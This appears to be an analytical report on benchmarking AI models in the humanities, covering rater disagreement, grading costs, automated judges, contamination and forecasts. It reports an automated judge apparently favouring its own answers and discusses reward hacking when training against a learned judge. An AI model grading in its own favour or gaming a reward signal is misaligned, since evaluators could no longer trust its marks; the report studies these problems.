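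Computer scientists don't agree much better. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, puts agreement among human reviewers at two leading machine-learning conferences in the "slight to fair" range. Adding GPT-5 to the panel generally maintained or raised agreement, whereas adding DeepSeek's model lowered it sharply. This is further evidence that a strong model can resemble another referee. But a reviewer who always gives roughly the score most people would give will raise a panel's agreement without noticing anything the others missed.

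### What to do with conflicting ratings

Discussion works best on disagreements caused by carelessness or misreading, as the LMCA meetings showed, because someone can point to the line a colleague overlooked. But it is slow. Four people meeting for seven hours used 28 hours of expert time, or about half an hour for each of the 52 objections, not counting the original ratings. People can also agree for bad reasons, such as tiredness or deference to a confident senior colleague. Cooper and colleagues guard against this by keeping every original rating beside the revised one, so anyone can see what changed.

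Averaging the raters' scores takes less effort and needs no meeting. If two raters correlate at 0.72 and their errors are independent, a perfect judge would correlate at about 0.91 with the average of two raters and 0.95 with the average of four. But the objection to relocation has a middling average score of 0.42, even though one rater thought it nearly worthless and another thought it strong. A model that gave it 0.42 would get full marks without understanding either rater's view.

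Testers can avoid this by keeping all the ratings and scoring the model against each of them. Researchers who study argument quality call this approach perspectivism, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues for it in that field. A tester could ask the model to predict how the raters would divide, or to mark an essay first as a formalist would and then as a historicist would. Giving credit for matching at least one expert would be a mistake, because random guesses would often earn it. If the experts' ratings include two of the three marks on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, a random guess will match at least one expert two times in three.

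For literature, Hershcovich and colleagues propose using several reference answers, which suits texts with more than one defensible meaning. This doesn't help when scholars accept the same readings but disagree about which is more interesting. For philosophy, Cooper and colleagues suggest preventing some disagreements by choosing texts that state their background assumptions, so that raters needn't guess what the writer already knew.

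### Whether agreement rewards orthodoxy

A model can match a panel's ratings by reasoning well or by learning what most experts like. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) gives a small example of why this is a worry. Two researchers rated the relevance of 280 papers and agreed only modestly (kappa 0.31). Kappa was 0.17 between one of them and Claude, and about zero between the other and ChatGPT. Both researchers gave the top rating to 31 papers. Claude gave it to six of those, and to 25 others that the researchers had rated lower. The paper interprets this as a pull towards the mainstream, with the model picking work that represented the literature and the researchers picking work that contributed to it. That may be right, but the small overlap is weak evidence for it, because any other difference in taste would also have led the model to choose different papers.

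The most popular view among experts also changes. In the philosophy departments that Bourget and Chalmers could compare across their 2009 and 2020 surveys, the most popular view in 2009 was that aesthetic value is objective, and in 2020 that it is subjective. A model that had learned to agree with the most popular view in 2009 would have disagreed with the most popular one in 2020, although no one had refuted the earlier view.

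Averaging referees' ratings puts unusual work at a disadvantage. A paper that one referee rates 95 and another rates 45 gets the same average as a paper that both rate 70, but people are more likely to still be arguing about the first in ten years. GPT-5 Pro tends to avoid extreme ratings, which would have a similar effect. Cooper and colleagues raise the possibility that safety training makes models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers have to do. They found that more capable models were generally better at rating objections, so any such effect wasn't strong enough to reverse that trend. However, a test based on a few colleagues' ratings would not reveal an orthodoxy that those colleagues share.

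Agreement about arguments probably favors conventional views less than agreement about conclusions does. The LMCA raters largely agreed on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, and their rules give no credit for pointing out what most philosophers believe. A model could therefore score well while defending a position that hardly anyone holds. It would have more trouble with an argument that rests on an unfamiliar intuition, because raters can only partly set aside their own sense of what is plausible, as the dispute over freedom and the missing legs showed.

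## What grading costs and when a model can do it

Having several experts mark each answer multiplies the cost. Testers who can't afford this can set questions that a computer can mark, or use a language model to grade the answers.

### Checking against known answers

RISE, a group at the University of Basel that advises researchers, tests how well models transcribe historical documents and extract information from them. The documents include medieval manuscripts, library cards and eighteenth-century newspaper adverts. A program compares each response with an answer people prepared. In March, RISE (2026) reported spending about $453 on 60,896 requests to 65 models, or three quarters of a cent each.

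The group has since logged more than 166,000 requests. According to RISE's *New benchmark*, a page of announcements, testing two new models in November took 1,268 requests, or 634 each. At March's average price, that would cost about $5 per model. But prices vary widely. On a set of adverts in old German type, GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.8 for $0.016, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 for $0.98.

These figures leave out the work of preparing the answers. For a new task based on Basel's 1890 address book, one person checked the position of all 5,494 entries by hand. RISE's *Two new papers on LLM benchmarking for humanities tasks* describes an argument that such answers reflect scholars' explicit choices of interpretation, not objective correctness. Once the answers are prepared, a program can mark every later model against them. When RISE found mistakes in its answers for some library cards, it corrected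 them and re-scored the stored responses without asking experts to reread anything.

Automatic checking can also give a capable model a very low score. In the address book task, models have to give each entry's position in pixels. Gemini 4 Argon used a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead and scored about 1 out of 100, but would have scored about 95 if its answers had been read on that scale. RISE acknowledges that the task measures both finding the entries and reporting them in the right form. A historian would have spotted the problem in a few seconds, but automatic checking is meant to avoid paying historians to look at every response.

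### What experts' time costs

Judging an argument takes much longer than comparing two transcriptions. Cooper and colleagues say that rating an objection in LMCA, their dataset of philosophical arguments, takes about 5 to 15 minutes when the texts are short. At that speed, the 2,140 ratings in the 2026 version would have taken 178 to 535 hours. The true figure is probably higher, because some texts are long and the estimate excludes discussions between raters.

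Published pay rates give a rough idea of the cost. *KoBLEX* (2025), a benchmark of Korean legal questions, paid each expert about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate 60 more, an estimated two and a half hours of work at $30 an hour. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which tests models on whole books, also paid its postgraduate annotators $30 an hour. Simpler work costs less. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) reports paying 23 annotators, most with bachelor's degrees, an average of $8.83 an hour, or about $14,000 in total, for work that included converting documents into structured text.

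LMCA's ratings would cost about $5,400 to $16,000 at $30 an hour, or $18,000 to $54,000 if professors charged $100 an hour. An AI company could easily afford either, though many history departments could not. Finding the experts may be harder than paying them. Emery Cooper rated 1,445 of LMCA's objections, which would take three to nine full working weeks at the speed assumed in these estimates.

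Writing a test can take longer still. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial spreadsheets, took about 2,095 hours to develop, including its tasks, rubric and automated judge. That would cost about $63,000 at $30 an hour. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and calls the cost of this approach "prohibitive".

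### Paying once or paying for every model

The total cost of a test has two parts:

total cost = cost of writing the test + (number of models × cost of grading one model)

For tests that use experts, the second part depends mainly on whether experts have to read anything new when a company releases another model:

| Test | Expert work done once | Expert work for each new model |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Preparing and checking the known answers | None |
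| LMCA | 2,140 ratings | None |
| LALA | 236 questions with ideal answers | 236 marks |
| ProHist-Bench | 400 questions with 10,891 criteria | 10,891 yes-or-no decisions, if people do the grading |

LMCA avoids recurring grading costs because every model rates the same objections, and Cooper and colleagues can compare each model's ratings with the ones they already have. This works only because the models don't write anything new for the experts to read. Testing whether a model can write a good objection, or a good essay on Lexington, means paying someone to read each attempt.

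LALA's experts gave 4,012 marks, one for each of 17 models' answers to 236 questions. Foster and colleagues don't report how long this took, but at five minutes an answer it would have taken about 334 hours, and each further model would add about 20. Having historians grade ProHist-Bench, the test on Chinese imperial examinations, would take even longer. If a historian could check one criterion every ten seconds, grading one model would take about 30 hours and all 18 about 545.

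Models can help write a test. For ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), which has 1,346 professional and academic tasks, experts supplied each task and a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted a rubric for experts to revise. This may save a lot of time, but it could also bias the criteria towards what those models would have written.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* reports that the historians behind ProHist-Bench tried using models to help write reference answers but stopped because the models struggled with specialist terms and with classical Chinese sentences that omit the subject. Six historians each wrote 100 questions with answers and grading criteria, and colleagues reviewed every one.

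### How a judge can get answers wrong and still rank models well

An automated judge makes repeated grading affordable. In LALA, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the models almost exactly as human graders did (a rank correlation of 0.988), although its marks on individual questions often differed from theirs (a correlation of 0.619). The average difference was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 2.

This is possible because random errors shrink when averaged over many questions. Suppose the judge's marks differ randomly from the human marks with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is 30 per cent of the scale and large for one answer. Averaged over the 222 questions in the comparison, it falls to 0.6/√222, or about 0.04, which is two percentage points. The models' human scores ranged from about 3 to 72 per cent, so errors of that size would only change the order of models that were already close together. In fact,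 13 of the 17 models had the same rank in both lists, and none moved by more than two places.

Sol was also harsher than people, giving an average of 33.4 per cent compared with their 39.7. This doesn't affect the ranking as long as the judge is about equally harsh to every model. The rank correlation is still 0.982 without the two base models, which were far behind the rest and easy to rank.

People and Sol also marked different answers. Sol's mark for each question is an average over answers to up to ten reworded versions, and some rewordings changed the task. One question asked for a "Miltonic sonnet", which has a particular structure, but a reworded version asked for a sonnet inspired by Milton. The correlation of 0.619 therefore doesn't show how closely Sol and a human expert would agree about the same answer.

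Two automated judges, Sol and the much smaller Qwen3 14B, marked the same 36,227 responses and gave identical marks to 66.5 per cent of them. Qwen's average mark of 41.5 per cent was closer than Sol's to the human average, but it ranked the models less well, with a correlation of 0.819. It put GPT-OSS 120B second, while people and Sol both put that model eleventh. A judge that is too generous to some models and too harsh to others can still have the right average.

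One of Qwen's grading mistakes involved a joke. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B explained instead that Rob had bought a vinyl record with a song about a gardener. Qwen gave this full marks for explaining a double meaning, and Sol gave it zero.

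Foster and colleagues suspect that Qwen wasn't capable enough to mark such answers. They cite JudgeBench, a test of automated judges on which models judged difficult answers about as well as they solved the underlying problems. Giving the judge a reference answer can help. Sol failed the question about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply, yet when given the ideal answer, it gave zero to nearly all the failed attempts. No model produced a good analysis that differed from the ideal answer, so Sol's ability to recognise one is untested.

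ProHist-Bench chose its judge by comparing six candidate models with historians on 50 sampled instances. The historians and the candidates decided whether model responses met each criterion. DeepSeek-R1 agreed best with the historians, with an average correlation of 0.77 across single criteria and total scores. If this were an ordinary correlation over 50 answers, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.63 and 0.86. The 0.77 may also be slightly too high, because the best of six candidates on a small sample probably benefited from some luck.

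DeepSeek-R1's grading is good enough to tell strong models from weak ones. Qwen3-235B scored 28.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 2.7, and grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. They could easily explain the gap of less than 0.2 points between the second- and third-place models, and DeepSeek-R1 itself was in second place.

### Judges that mark their own work

Models may favour their own answers when grading, a bias called self-preference. Unlike random error, it doesn't shrink as a tester adds questions. Foster and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 favoured its own responses more than human judges did. In another study they cite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured answers from their own model families, even after the researchers allowed for differences in quality.

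LALA's results fit this pattern. These are the scores of the five models that people ranked highest:

| Model | Marked by people (%) | Marked by Sol (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3 | 62.0 | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4 | 52.9 | −11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9 | 56.0 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.1 | 41.6 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.1 | 38.1 | −11.0 |

Sol marked four of the five models about ten points lower than people did, but marked itself only four points lower. This moved it from third place to second, above Gemini. Sol may have handled the reworded questions better than the others did, and safety filters blocked a few of Fable's answers. But it is reasonable to suspect that Sol favored its own answers, especially since the answers were labeled with the names of the models that wrote them.

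The rank correlation is still 0.988, because swapping two neighbours among 17 models barely changes it. But people often most want to know which of two leading models is better. Testers should at least remove the models' names and use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. They can also take the lowest mark from several judges, as LEXam does. *Xpertbench* gives its judge examples that experts have graded, which is meant to make the marks reflect professional standards rather than the judge's own biases.

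With these precautions, automated judges are good enough to rank models whose scores aren't too close, as long as experts check a sample of the marks. They also cost much less than human graders. If Sol's grading cost ten cents an answer, marking all 36,227 responses would cost about $3,600. Human graders who earned $30 an hour and spent five minutes on each answer would cost about $91,000.

### Marking a single essay

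Averaging makes rankings reliable, but it doesn't help a student or scholar with only one essay. A typical difference of 0.42 on LALA's scale equals 21 marks out of 100, though some of that may come from differences in the answers.

A detailed rubric reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes only if those mistakes are independent. When a judge wrongly ticks one of 27 criteria because it overlooked a date, the total hardly changes. But if it misunderstands the essay's main claim, it may get ten criteria wrong in the same direction.

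Some judges are also lenient. In *MBABench-2.0*, the judge missed real mistakes at a much higher rate than it reported nonexistent ones. *MBABench-2.0* accepts this because it lets good spreadsheets pass and most attempts fail anyway. An examiner deciding whether someone should qualify as a lawyer needs a judge that errs the other way, since one overlooked error can make a legal opinion worthless. Lenient grading can go badly wrong, as when an automated grader gave high marks to the three failed Polish judgments. For now, a model can suggest where an examiner should look, but it shouldn't decide whether an essay passes.

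### A judge trained on experts' ratings

Researchers can also use experts' ratings to train a better judge. In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described training Qwen 3.6-27B on ratings from LMCA. For each objection, the model had to answer with a digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. If it gave 6 and 7 a probability of 50% each, the rating was 6.5. Training rewarded it for putting its probability near the expert's rating, so a small error reduced the reward less than a large one.

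Experts would need 29 to 86 hours to rate the roughly 343 objections used for training, at 5 to 15 minutes each. The trained model ranked the test objections better than the original Qwen on all five splits of the data into training and test sets, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. More training would probably help. On one of the splits, going through the training data twelve times instead of three cut the ranking error from 0.076 to 0.053, compared with 0.111 for the original model.

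Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. One test set included 100 that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the bad objections | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more by original model (%) | Rated 0.9 or more by trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58 | 0.72 | 29 | 0 |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10 | 0 |

The original Qwen may have rated fluent, confident prose as good reasoning. The dataset may also exaggerate the problem, because Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some machine-written objections that other automated judges had overrated.

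The trained model kept its lead over the original model when the objections were paraphrased, though on Mandarin translations it did worse than the original in two of the five divisions. It therefore probably hadn't just memorised phrases or learned to distrust a machine's style. It could still rely on a cue that survives paraphrasing, such as how many separate points an objection makes. It was also trained and tested on ratings from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that it would agree with philosophers outside the small group who gave those ratings.

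The researchers hope to use such judges as reward models, training another model to write objections the judge rates highly. This requires a much more accurate judge than ranking models does, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a model writes 100 objections, of which five are good. A judge like the original Qwen might give top ratings to all five and to 29 per cent of the other 95. About 28 of the 33 rewarded objections would then be bad.

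The trained judge gave top ratings to none of the 58 bad machine-written objections. But with so few examples, its true error rate could be as high as 5 per cent. At that rate, about five bad objections would get top ratings along with the five good ones, so half of the objections rewarded in training would still be bad. The bad share would then grow as the model learned what those five had in common and wrote more like them. The researchers expect this kind of exploitation, known as reward hacking, to be a major challenge.

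A fixed set of old objections can't show how serious the problem would be, because nobody wrote them to fool this judge. Researchers would have to train a model against the judge, then ask experts who haven't seen the judge's ratings whether the new objections were better. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating 200 objections would take 17 to 50 hours of expert time.

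## Contamination and what models have already read

Reusing the same questions for every new model saves money but gives the questions more time to get into training data. Contamination is a model's prior exposure to a test's questions, its answers or the scholarship that establishes the answers. It is harder to define in the humanities than in most fields, because scholars are expected to have read a great deal before they start work.

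### Four kinds of exposure

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for a translation of the Palmyrene line on Regina's tombstone. Suppose a tester also asks why Barates, who put up the stone, left their marriage out of that line. Earlier reading or a web search could help a model in four ways:

- Its training data contained the exam question and the official answer.
- It had memorised the inscription, including the longer Latin text.
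- It had read historians' explanations of the omission and repeats one of them.
- It searches the web during the test and finds the answer there.

A leaked exam question is the only kind of exposure that always spoils a result. Whether other kinds do depends on what the tester wants to measure. A classicist who knows an inscription by heart isn't cheating, and looking things up is a normal part of research unless the page consulted is a copy of the answer key.

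### Leaked questions

Much of the evidence on leaked questions concerns MMLU, an old multiple-choice test of 57 subjects including philosophy, history and law. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for nine questions from each subject. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. This method flagged 13.8 per cent of the questions overall and 10.3 per cent of those in the humanities, the lowest rate of any category.

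Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, at 66.7 per cent (six of nine questions), but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 93 per cent. Philosophy and "moral disputes" supplied eight of the 12 flagged humanities questions, and the other four came from the 99 questions in the remaining eleven humanities subjects.

A question can be online without a model having learned it, so Reddy and Karmakar also reworded 100 questions from six subjects and gave the originals and the rewordings to six models from 2024 and 2025. In the most heavily altered version, which described people and things indirectly instead of naming them, accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics but only 2.1 in history. Even a model that relied purely on reasoning could lose some accuracy on this version, because it would first have to work out that "the philosopher of Königsberg"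 is Kant. Reddy and Karmakar are therefore too strict in saying that such a model would lose nothing. When the wording changed but the names stayed, accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points, but GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9. GPT-4o had written the new versions, which may have helped it.

Reddy and Karmakar also argue that the largest falls came in the most contaminated subjects. But the law and ethics questions came from "professional law" and "moral scenarios", neither of which is among the 15 subjects with the highest contamination rates in the web search.

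Reddy and Karmakar's last experiment hid part of each question. In one version, the model saw the question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and had to supply the missing option. In the other, it had to fill in a missing word. They count 72.5 per cent of the questions as contaminated on this evidence. Filling in the missing word is weak evidence, because anyone who knows the subject can often guess it from the rest of the sentence. A model is much less likely to reproduce a wrong option word for word without having seen it, and the models did this 14.2 per cent of the time on average. Some of those options must have been guessable too, but the result is fairly good evidence that MMLU questions had leaked.

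*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an earlier experiment of the same kind and concludes that testers can rarely rule out contamination, which makes a score weaker evidence of capability. That seems right. But it also attributes strong benchmark results in general to test material in the training data, and a 14 per cent rate on one old test doesn't support so broad a claim.

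### Memorised books

A model can also have memorised the text a question is about. *Speak, Memory* (2023) investigated which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. A. Feder Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in much finer detail in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. (Emery Cooper, who rated philosophical objections for LMCA, is a different person.) They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training.

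They worked through each book in overlapping passages of 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model received the first 50 tokens, and the researchers calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. p is about 0.5 per cent if every factor is 0.9, and about one in a quadrillion if every factor is 0.5. The researchers counted a passage as memorised when p was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. Text that a model hasn't seen is almost never that predictable. A version of Meta's Llama 1 gave one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 35 per cent.

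Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and it produced an almost perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from its opening words. So a tester can't assume that a model has memorised a book just because the book was in its training data, or that it hasn't because the book is long.

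This method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so outsiders can't easily use it on the closed models that lead most rankings. It also detects only word-for-word memorization, and a model that can't reproduce a page of *1984* may still have been trained on hundreds of essays about it.

How much memorisation matters depends on the question. If a tester quotes a passage from a novel and asks what happens next, a model that has memorised the novel can continue the text. If the tester asks how a metaphor in the passage works, memorising the novel helps the model only as much as knowing the book well would help a critic.

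Training data can also make a model worse at reproducing old texts. Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, tested 11 models on 1,030 pages of eighteenth-century Russian books and found that they tended to modernise the text. If a model replaces old spellings with the ones most common in its training data, the page is easy to read, but a historian of the language can't rely on it.

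### When the answer is already in the literature

Choosing a humanities question without an agreed answer doesn't prevent contamination, because hundreds of people may have already published good answers to it. Nobody knows who fired first at Lexington, for example, but a model that casts doubt on the traditional account may be repeating what Harold Murdock wrote in 1916. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because nobody has solved them, so a model can't have read the solution.

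Testers can't solve this by penalising models for knowing Murdock, because a historian writing about Lexington needs to have read him. Lawyers likewise have to know what courts and commentators have said. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* even awards points for citing the historian Naitō Konan. Having read earlier scholarship contaminates a test of originality, but it is legitimate knowledge when the test is about the state of the field.

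A simple first check is to ask the question again without the documents, as Kierans and colleagues did with the encyclopedia's moral arguments. If the model does just as well, it was probably relying on what it already knew. A much better result with the documents suggests that the model is using them, though it may still take its interpretation from elsewhere.

Testers can also change the evidence in a way that should change the argument. For example, a tester could move Sergeant Munroe's 1825 recollection of a shot from the tavern into his 1775 statement and tell the model to rely only on the documents supplied. Testimony from the month of the event deserves more weight than a memory recorded 50 years later, so a model weighing the evidence would treat the shot as more credible, while one reciting what historians have written would probably still treat it as a late and doubtful story.

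Testers could compare a model's scores on famous and obscure poems. Suppose the model scores 80 on famous poems and 60 on obscure ones, while critics who have not worked on either group score 75 and 70. The critics' five-point drop suggests that the obscure poems are slightly harder. The other 15 points of the model's drop are a rough estimate of how much published criticism raised its score on the famous poems, although critics will also remember things they have read about those poems.

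None of these checks can establish that an argument is new. Specialists have to search the literature to establish that, and they may miss a thesis or an article in another language.

### Answers found during the test

Many models can now search the web during a test, so a benchmark can leak then even if the model never saw it in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include a URL containing the benchmark's name or a question's number, which steers the model towards the benchmark and away from the subject. In the next, the model finds context from the benchmark that narrows down the possible answers. In the worst, it finds a page with both the question and the official answer, which it can copy.

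Such leaks may partly explain why HistAgent correctly answered some history questions from Humanity's Last Exam that its underlying model had failed. Better access to sources is the more likely reason, but the exam was already public, so HistAgent could have found some of the answers on pages that reproduced it. Ruling this out would require a log of the pages it visited.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the possibility that a model already knows the answer and searches only to confirm it. A tester can check by running the same questions with search turned off.

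Blocking pages that mention the benchmark would stop the crudest copying, but a model could still find a journal article that answers the question. Many tests should allow this. GPT-6.2 Astra identified the artist of the 1808 sketchbook partly through a footnote in a doctoral thesis, as a good historian might have.

### Hutchinson's comparison of history benchmarks

Contamination is central to one of the most pessimistic assessments of AI's ability to do history, Hutchinson's *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026). Hutchinson compared five benchmarks of historical skill and reported a "collapse" in performance from contaminated to decontaminated data, from Western to global history, and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. He concluded that models are good at recognising patterns but that even frontier models cannot reason historically.

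The trouble with such a comparison is that benchmarks differ in many ways at once. Two general tests show how much this matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, built what they call a contamination-free version of MMLU, and GPT-4o scored 14.6 points lower on it. They also measured its score at each stage of rewriting:

| Test | GPT-4o's score (%) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0 |
| MMLU-CF questions before rewriting | 79.8 |
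| After rewording the questions | 78.6 |
| After also shuffling the options | 77.9 |
| After also replacing some options with "None of the other choices" | 73.4 |

More than half of the 14.6-point gap was there before any rewriting. Some of that may be due to leaked MMLU questions, but Zhao and colleagues had also deliberately chosen harder questions, since nearly a third of MMLU's were easy. Replacing options lowered scores by another 4.5 points, but it probably made the questions harder too. Rewording and shuffling, which don't change the difficulty much, lowered scores by only 1.9 points. Zhao and colleagues found a larger drop when they applied their changes to MMLU itself, so leakage probably inflated its scores somewhat, but contamination accounts for far less than the full gap.

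Some of MMLU-CF's questions are also faulty. One asks for the capital of the Hoysalas, a medieval Indian dynasty, and counts only Dwarasamudra as correct, although another option, Halebeedu, is the modern name of the same place.

Comparing the same models on a single exam avoids most of these problems. *Lost in Historical Time* tested eight models on three years of Poland's school-leaving history exams. Almost all did worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 points, which fits Hutchinson's claim that models are better at some countries' histories than others'. The gap was negligible for the two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Poland is a Western country, and HiST-LLM's older models were weakest on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, so the gap may persist for regions with less written about them.

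The evidence for the claim about open answers is weaker. On the Polish exam, seven of the eight models got close to full marks for their essays, and the short questions separated the models more. The best model on HiST-LLM, which is multiple choice, scored 46 per cent. Comparing the two tests doesn't show that models do better on essays than on multiple choice, though, because the models are two years apart and the Polish essays are at school level.

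Hutchinson submitted his article in November 2025, and later results make its strongest claim hard to defend. All eight models scored at or above the 94th centile of the Polish candidates, whose average mark was 44.1 per cent. One of the hardest questions for the models was to identify the oldest of three documents and justify the answer from the sources. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 earned full marks every time, GPT-5.4 scored one point in one of three attempts, and the other four models scored zero. On another question about dating, six models based their answers on what the sources described rather than on who wrote them and when, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 avoided this mistake. Both questions test basic historical reasoning, which some models can do. The sketchbook case, in which Astra followed a trail of evidence to an unread diary, is even harder to dismiss as pattern recognition.

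On Polish essay topics that called for an argument against the thesis in the question, GPT-5.4 agreed with the thesis two thirds of the time. Those essays averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, and the essays that argued against the thesis averaged 14.69. *Lost in Historical Time* interprets this as evidence that the marking rewards fluency. The high marks might instead reflect fair credit for well-argued dissent, but a habit of agreeing with the question is a weakness in a historian.

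Contamination could have raised these scores, because the exam papers and official answers are online. The study's counterargument is that scores varied little from year to year, although the 2023 questions had been public for longest, and that models did worst on difficult Polish material they could have memorised. Both findings are evidence against simple copying. A better test would compare scores on the 2025 exam with those on earlier exams for only GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were both released before candidates sat the 2025 exam.

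Hutchinson is right that a high multiple-choice score is poor evidence of historical reasoning. But the fall in scores from one benchmark to another can't show that models are unable to reason about history, and newer models have done some of what he thought they couldn't do.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to keep the questions secret. According to Epoch AI, LMCA's texts and ratings are not public, and researchers must ask Redwood Research for access. This makes leaked answers much less likely, although testers still have to send the questions to a company's model and trust the company not to train on them. Secrecy doesn't address the published scholarship that models have already read. It is also a bigger drawback in the humanities than in mathematics, because readers can't see whether they would have agreed with the ratings.

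As a reasonable compromise, Zhao and colleagues planned to publish 10,000 questions and keep another 10,000 of similar difficulty secret. Before publication, models' scores on the two halves differed by less than one point in 96 per cent of cases. If a later model does much better on the public half, those questions have probably leaked into its training data. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes like the one about the Hoysala capital. But a humanities test would need twice as many expert-written questions to use this method.

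Altering a text makes memory less useful and can reveal when a model is reciting the original instead of reading what is in front of it. But altered texts can also be unrealistic. Scholars do meet corrupt copies and forgeries, but they don't usually find the word "genome" in a passage of Kant. In LALA, that word was enough to set off Claude Fable 5's safety filters. A careless change can also make a text incoherent, so someone who knows it well has to check that the new version still has a sensible answer.

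Questions with false premises work similarly, since critics are unlikely to have published explanations of something that doesn't happen in the play. They are good for catching the habit of agreement seen in the Polish essays. But a model can reject the premise about Othello's jealousy because it remembers what critics have said about the scene, so success doesn't prove that it read the lines closely. And if most of the questions have false premises, a model will do well by objecting to everything, so testers need to mix in plenty of sound questions, including some that look suspicious.

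Testers can instead use material that appeared after a model's training. Law is well suited to this because courts keep issuing decisions that no commentator has discussed. Critics could use a novel the week it is published, before the reviews come out. The Polish examiners write new history questions every year, at no cost to the people testing AI. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that frequent updates make evaluation expensive, and scores from different years are hard to compare because one year's questions may be easier. The method also favours recent subjects. Even a new question about the Tang dynasty covers a subject that scholars have discussed for centuries, and the model may have read most of what they wrote.

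Archives that nobody has digitised or catalogued offer the best protection, because they can keep both the evidence and its interpretation out of a model's reach. Testers would have to photograph the documents and give them to the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) made a related distinction when he defended Breen's early experiments, pointing out that Breen was giving models the original sources to work on rather than asking them to recall facts. A realistic test, though, would need to give the model the whole collection, not just the relevant letters.

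There is also no published scholarship to check the answers against, so someone has to solve the problem first and keep the solution private, as the sketchbook's two curators happened to do. Historians who did this on purpose would have to delay publishing their discoveries until the test was over. Once they published, the problem would no longer be a clean test for any model trained afterwards.

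## Do humanities results change capability forecasts?

Forecasts of AI progress mostly use results from software, mathematics and science, because forecasters need measurements they can compare across models. Such measurements are scarce in the humanities, where grading is slow and experts disagree. Whether the reliance on other fields matters depends on what is being forecast and on how closely a model's ability in the humanities follows its ability in those fields.

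### What forecasts rest on

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half its attempts. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take software engineers two hours, its horizon is two hours, even if it finishes in five minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the leading models' horizon on software and research tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, or 28 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster.

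METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including science questions, mathematics contests, video and self-driving, but it did not look at humanities scholarship. The horizons differed between fields, and in early results those for operating a computer through its screen were roughly a hundred times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude. It also says that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee could do in that time than to what someone who knows the job could do. That difference is large for a curator who has worked with one collection for twenty years.

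METR could measure a horizon for historians' work even if grading were noisy. Suppose graders fail one good essay in five and pass one bad essay in five. A model that truly succeeds with probability p then appears to succeed with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. When p is 0.5, this is also 0.5, so the 50 per cent horizon does not change. But even a perfect model would appear to succeed only 80 per cent of the time, so testers could say little about reliability. Lenient graders would also make the horizon look longer than it is.

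Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI also publishes scores on LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical objections, but doesn't say in its description of the test whether those scores count towards the index.

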